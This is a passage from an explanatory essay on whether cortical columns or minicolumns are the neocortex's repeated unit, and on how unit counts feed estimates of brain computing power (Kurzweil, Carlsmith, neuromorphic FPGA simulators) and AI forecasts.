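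*A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (2025) gives the column a much more definite job, as a variable that is either on or off and stands for one feature or concept, such as a line at a certain angle or the letter B. Neurons in different layers process different evidence about whether the feature is present: from neighbouring features, from the larger patterns it could belong to, and from the smaller patterns that make it up. This column is a lot like Kurzweil's recognizer for a letter, but very unlike Hawkins's column, which learns models of a great many objects. People who agree that the cortex repeats one unit can therefore still disagree about whether that unit stores one thing or thousands, and a count of units means little until they settle this.

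Horton and Adams base their argument on animals that manage without columns. A contributor to Numenta's forum isn't quite fair to them in summing up part of the critics' case as the view that nobody knows what a column does, so it may do nothing. Numenta makes the testable claim that cells in a minicolumn share a response to incoming signals but behave differently during sequences the animal has learned. In its summary, the company acknowledges that the shared response is extremely difficult to detect in a strand 35 to 50 micrometres wide. It also points out that critics have taken differing responses within a minicolumn as evidence against the idea, when the theory predicts them. An experiment would have to record the same cells during familiar sequences and unfamiliar stimuli to tell the two views apart.

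The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a different objection to Kurzweil's recognizers in his 2012 *New Yorker* review of *How to Create a Mind*. He mainly argued that a theory of the mind has to explain how people think and behave, and that Kurzweil hardly engages with psychology. He also wrote that engineers had already built many hierarchical pattern recognizers, which worked well only on narrow tasks. That remark is now outdated, since deep neural networks also build complex patterns out of simpler ones and handle a much wider range of tasks. The main criticism still holds, because neither a machine's success nor an exact count of 300 million recognizers would show that people think in the same way as the machine.

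Some critics of a universal circuit think that cortical areas share a way of learning instead. The forum thread on *Confusing cortical columns* also quotes a 2020 paper, *Circuital and Developmental Explanations for the Cortex*, which accepts that the neocortex is remarkably uniform but argues that no fixed circuit could perform so many functions. It proposes a basic circuit that its input gradually changes, until different areas do different things. On this account, Mountcastle could be right about the newborn cortex and wrong about the adult one. An engineer would then copy the starting circuit and the learning rule, and the copies would soon diverge.

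### Keep, retire or replace

Haueis and Margulies judge the concept of the cortical column by how well it serves its central purpose, identifying a building block of the neocortex. They think scientists should retire a concept that keeps failing at its central purpose even as methods improve. They find three persistent problems with the column concept: missing boundaries, areas with non-columnar responses, and variation between and within species. They then describe three options for neuroscientists.

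One option is to keep the column as the building block. Its defenders would then have to solve all three problems, which remain unsolved after seven decades of research. Another is to stop looking for a building block at this scale. Horton and Adams favour this, and expect progress to come from painstaking descriptions of the circuits in each area. Researchers could still study how columns develop, or use them to test whether a new brain scanner can detect such fine detail.

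Da Costa and Martin propose replacing the column with the canonical microcircuit as the cortex's building block. This microcircuit is a repeated pattern of connections between types of neuron, which researchers worked out from recordings and stained cells in the cat's primary visual cortex. It adds detail to the usual description of the route from the thalamus through the layers by separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons. In this circuit, layers 2 and 3 exchange signals with layer 5, which also connects to layer 6. The signals from the thalamus are weak, and most of the excitatory connections come from other cortical neurons. These cortical connections can amplify a weak input that matches a pattern in the wiring, while inhibition suppresses neurons that are only slightly active.

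The canonical microcircuit avoids two of the column's problems, because it doesn't need sharp boundaries and its neighbouring neurons may respond to quite different stimuli. Whether it holds for all mammals is still unknown, and Wallace and colleagues cite work that found no support for a standard minicolumn with a fixed set of cells and connections. Even so, the microcircuit seems a better candidate than the column for a common principle, because the evidence for repeated kinds of connection is much stronger than for repeated blocks.

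The microcircuit also has no particular size. It specifies which types of neuron connect to which, but not how many neurons a copy contains or how far it extends. The group of neurons working together may change from one moment to the next, because a neuron that is not firing temporarily drops out of the circuit. The same piece of cortex could therefore count as one large microcircuit or as thousands of small overlapping ones, and the wiring diagram gives no reason to prefer either number. An engineer using the diagram to model the neocortex would need to know how many neurons and synapses to include, but not how many columns.

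## From unit counts to estimates of brain computing power

An engineer who wants to know how powerful a computer would have to be to match the neocortex can start from a count of units, provided that every unit costs about the same to simulate. The estimate takes three numbers:

operations per second = number of units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

In one cycle, every unit takes in its inputs and updates its output once. Researchers usually give the result in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Kurzweil counts "calculations", a looser term, but the difference hardly matters when estimates disagree by factors of ten or more.

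### Kurzweil's estimate

In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil allows 3,000 calculations to simulate one recognizer for one cycle, a figure he calls conservative, and assumes that the brain runs at about 100 cycles per second:

300 million recognizers × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles = 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second

He rounds this to 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. For memory, he allows 72 bytes per recognizer, or 21.6 billion bytes in total, which he rounds to 20 billion.

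Both requirements were modest even in 2012. In a self-interview on How to Create Mind's *About The Author* page, Kurzweil notes that personal computers could already have 20 billion bytes of memory and that the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Sequoia, ran at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his figures, a machine a hundred times faster than necessary already existed. He gives three reasons why AI still fell short of people. The only one about hardware is that AI researchers generally did not use supercomputers. The other two are that their programs could not build a hierarchy of patterns for themselves and that nobody had learned how to educate the programs.

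Kurzweil's allowances per recognizer are very small for a group of 100 neurons. At Hawkins's average of 5,000 synapses per neuron, the group has 500,000 synapses, so 3,000 calculations per cycle allows one for every 167 synapses. Memory is even more limited. Identifying one of 300 million recognizers takes 29 bits, or four bytes in practice, so 72 bytes could list at most 18 connections. Kurzweil is estimating the computation and memory needed for a simple device that he expects to do the same job as 100 neurons, with nearly all of their detail left out.

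His earlier estimates did not rely on recognizers. In his Edge talk *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, with 100 trillion connections all computing at once, which works out to 200 calculations per connection per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he arrived at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second but used a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. The recognizer-based estimate is therefore at the low end of that range and less than a two-hundredth of the figure in the talk.

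### When the number of units matters

Suppose the neocortex has N neurons, divided into units of n neurons each, and simulating one unit for one cycle takes c operations. There are N/n units, so simulating the whole neocortex for one cycle takes (N/n) × c operations. This total may or may not depend on the size of the unit, depending on how c changes with n.

If c rises in proportion to the number of neurons or synapses in the unit, n cancels out. Hawkins's figures imply 500 million synapses in each of 150,000 columns, or 7.5 × 10¹³ in all. If the same sheet were divided into 600,000 columns, each would have 125 million synapses and the total would be unchanged. *Brain limits*, a calculation on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, uses a method that doesn't depend on where column boundaries fall. It multiplies about 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations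 per second. With Hawkins's lower number of synapses, the same method gives 7.5 × 10¹⁴.

If c is the same whatever the unit's size, the estimate is proportional to the count. The table applies Kurzweil's 3,000 calculations and 100 cycles to some of the other counts.

| Unit | Number of units | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins's cortical columns | 150,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Minicolumns, at the density in parallel slices | 55 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
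| Minicolumns, at the density in upright slices | 170 million | 5.1 × 10¹³ |
| Kurzweil's recognizers | 300 million | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Groups of 100, with each neuron in three groups | 900 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |

The figure in the first row must be too low, because a column that learns models of a great many objects must need far more computation than a device that recognizes one letter. At that figure, five routine desktop computers of 2012, which Kurzweil puts at about 10¹⁰ calculations per second each, could have run all of Hawkins's columns. To reach Kurzweil's total, each column would need 6 million calculations per cycle.

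So the count affects the answer only if reproducing a unit's behaviour takes less computation than reproducing the behaviour of all its neurons. This is often true of machines. A programmer can replace a pocket calculator with a few lines of code, without simulating its transistors, because she knows what the calculator is for. Neuroscientists have not agreed on what a minicolumn or a cortical column is for. Kurzweil's figure of 3,000 calculations is plausible if a group of 100 neurons only recognizes one pattern. If the group does more, the estimate is too low, and a more accurate count of the groups would not correct it.

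### Minicolumns in hardware

*An FPGA-Based Massively Parallel Neuromorphic Cortex Simulator* (Wang, Thakur and van Schaik, 2018) describes a system that uses the minicolumn to save resources. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Its basic block is a minicolumn of 100 neurons of up to eight types, and up to 128 minicolumns make a hypercolumn. Each neuron follows the simple leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which it adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the charge passes a threshold.

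The chip can run at 200 million clock cycles per second, while a simulated neuron needs an update only once per millisecond. One physical minicolumn can therefore simulate 200,000 minicolumns in turn, which gives 20 million neurons in real time.

Wang and colleagues then let 128 minicolumns share each turn. This raises the total to about 2.6 billion neurons, but it works only while fewer than one minicolumn in 128 is active. They build on earlier work on cortex-sized networks by Johansson and Lansner, who had concluded that only about 0.01% of minicolumns are active at any moment. At that rate, 10,000 minicolumns could share a turn, so 128 leaves a wide margin.

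If the same held for Kurzweil's recognizers, and a computer could skip the inactive ones, updating 1% of them would take 9 × 10¹¹ calculations per second and updating 0.01% would take 9 × 10⁹. Either reduction is proportionally far larger than the difference between 55 million and 300 million units.

Grouping neurons into minicolumns mainly saves memory. Wang and colleagues consider communication between neurons a far harder problem than calculation, because storing a separate entry for every connection in a cortex-sized network would take hundreds of terabytes. Their chip instead stores several kilobytes of rules, such as one that connects each hypercolumn to its ten nearest neighbours. All neurons of one type within a minicolumn receive the same input, as a count of spikes.

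This depends on real wiring being just as regular. Ding and colleagues found that neurons in the mouse visual cortex connect selectively to individual partners, which a rule that gives every neuron of a type the same input can't represent. Wang and colleagues verified the system with a simplified auditory cortex of 100 million neurons, which shows that the chip can run a large network in real time. Reproducing what a real auditory cortex does would be a much harder test.

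The simulator doesn't support Kurzweil's less computationally demanding unit, since it still updates every active neuron individually. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs at least a multiplication for the leak, an addition for the input and a comparison with the threshold. Performing these three operations a thousand times a second for each of Kurzweil's 30 billion neurons takes 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is, by coincidence, exactly his figure. So 10¹⁴ would be just about enough to run one of the simplest neuron models if the synapses required no computation.

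### Estimates that count no columns

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He gives most weight to the "mechanistic method", which estimates how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's workings in enough detail to perform the same tasks. He considers estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

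Another approach starts from a part of the brain whose function engineers can already approximate, then scales up. *Brain limits* uses the retina. Each fibre of the optic nerve carries the result of about 100 additions, repeated about 100 times per second, or 10,000 additions per second. For a million fibres, that is 10¹⁰ additions per second, and multiplying by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's gives an estimate for the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly reached 10¹⁴ from a region of visual processing. Carlsmith trusts these estimates less, partly because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina.

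He also considers the brain's energy supply, which limits how much it can compute if Landauer's principle, the physical minimum on the energy needed to erase information, applies to it. He briefly discusses estimates based on the speed of communication inside the brain. One of these, from *Brain performance in FLOPS* by the research group AI Impacts, compares the brain with supercomputers by how fast each can follow the links in a network. The result is roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, based on the untested assumption that brains have the same ratio of calculation to communication as computers.

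Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does, which is easier to argue for than a minimum. Some methods may need much less, and a faithful copy of the brain could need much more. AI Impacts lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Three of these are from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ if the simulation includes the chemistry of metabolism. The level of detail therefore changes their estimate by a factor of ten million, although the brain and its number of columns stay the same.

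Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ falls within Carlsmith's range, but this is very weak evidence for 300 million recognizers. At 3,000 calculations per cycle and 100 cycles per second, any count from 33 million to 330 billion would give a result in that range, and 330 billion is several times the number of neurons in the whole brain. Errors can also cancel, since 30 million recognizers at 30,000 calculations each give the same total. Kurzweil had also already published the 10¹⁴ figure seven years before *How to Create a Mind*.

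The apparent agreement also disappears for memory. Carlsmith warns that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses, which is 500,000 times Kurzweil's 20 billion bytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

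Some of that detail may be unnecessary. Hawkins considers real synapses so unreliable that their strength is almost binary. Storing one bit for each of his 75 trillion synapses would take about 9 terabytes. That is still more than 400 times Kurzweil's figure, even without recording which neurons each synapse connects.

### What Hawkins infers from his columns

Hawkins's forecast rests on his theory of the cortex, not on an estimate of computing power. In a 2019 podcast interview, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, Hawkins predicted machines with human-like intelligence in under 20 years if AI researchers took up his ideas. He believed that he had the right framework for the cortical algorithm, with some details still to fill in, and that the hard part was therefore over. This argument depends on the columns being alike,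 so a different count, such as 600,000, would not make it stronger or weaker.

Byrnes was impressed, and the claim of uniformity moved him slightly towards expecting brain-inspired AI soon. He was also cautious, because so many people claim to have worked out the secrets of the brain. He wondered how a uniform neocortex could hold instincts as varied as language and an intuitive grasp of physics. He suspected that some of the mechanisms Hawkins describes, including the cells that track position on an object, evolved to work around the limits of biology and that engineers shouldn't copy them.

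In Hawkins's theory, thousands of columns each have their own model of a coffee cup. Byrnes suggests that a machine might do better with a single model of the world and many sets of coordinates for it. If so, much of what the columns store is duplicated, and a machine that copied all 150,000 columns would waste most of its memory. But he acknowledges that the columns' models may not match up well enough to merge, in which case the machine would have to keep them separate.

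Byrnes also considers how hard it would be for people to inspect the thoughts of a machine built on this plan. He imagines a column with 2,000 active neurons, which is 2% of Hawkins's 100,000, and supposes that each concept takes 200 of them. Each column would then have ten active concepts, and 150,000 columns would have 1.5 million. Dividing the same neurons among 600,000 smaller columns would give 2.5 active concepts per column and the same total. Byrnes guesses that interpreting a single second of thought might take 1,000 person-years.

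### From hardware to dates

Kurzweil uses his estimates of computing power to make forecasts. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book, in which he estimates that all living human brains combined perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. That is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ for each of the about 6.5 billion people alive at the time, slightly above the top of his range. He dated the "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, to about 2045, when he expected the hardware produced in one year to have a billion times the power of all those brains.

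A change in the count of units would move such dates by only a few years, because computing gets cheaper so quickly. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which is a doubling every 16 months over roughly 18 years. At that pace, replacing 300 million units with 55 million would bring affordable hardware forward by a little over three years, while moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other would shift the date by almost 18 years. Kurzweil keeps his earlier dates in the 2024 book: human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045.

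These dates depend on software as well as hardware. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected progress in brain science to supply the software in time. AI Impacts objects that he never measured that progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so he hasn't shown that the software would be ready.

The formula also covers only the computation needed to run a system, and training one can take vastly more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images. It uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one image, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned from about 5 million games against itself.

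Kurzweil acknowledges the problem in How to Create a Mind, where he says that even a perfect emulation of the neocortex, with all 300 million recognizers, would do nothing useful "without an education". If that emulation studied for 20 years at a person's pace, it would perform about 6 × 10²² calculations. A system that needed more examples than a child does would require more calculations.

Kurzweil's account of how to build AI also changed between the two later books. In 2012 he thought the mathematics of the neocortex was very similar to that of hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical method he had helped to pioneer. The method is used to infer unseen patterns, and patterns made of those patterns, from a sequence of observations. In 2024 he credited the surge in AI to neural networks with many layers, which researchers had largely neglected until computing became cheap enough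 in the mid-2010s. Such a network can start with random connection strengths, and training adjusts them until the outputs are right.

Today's strongest AI systems are large neural networks of this general kind. Engineers choose the number of layers and connections based on what works in training and what they can afford to run, and they did not build the networks by copying cortical columns.
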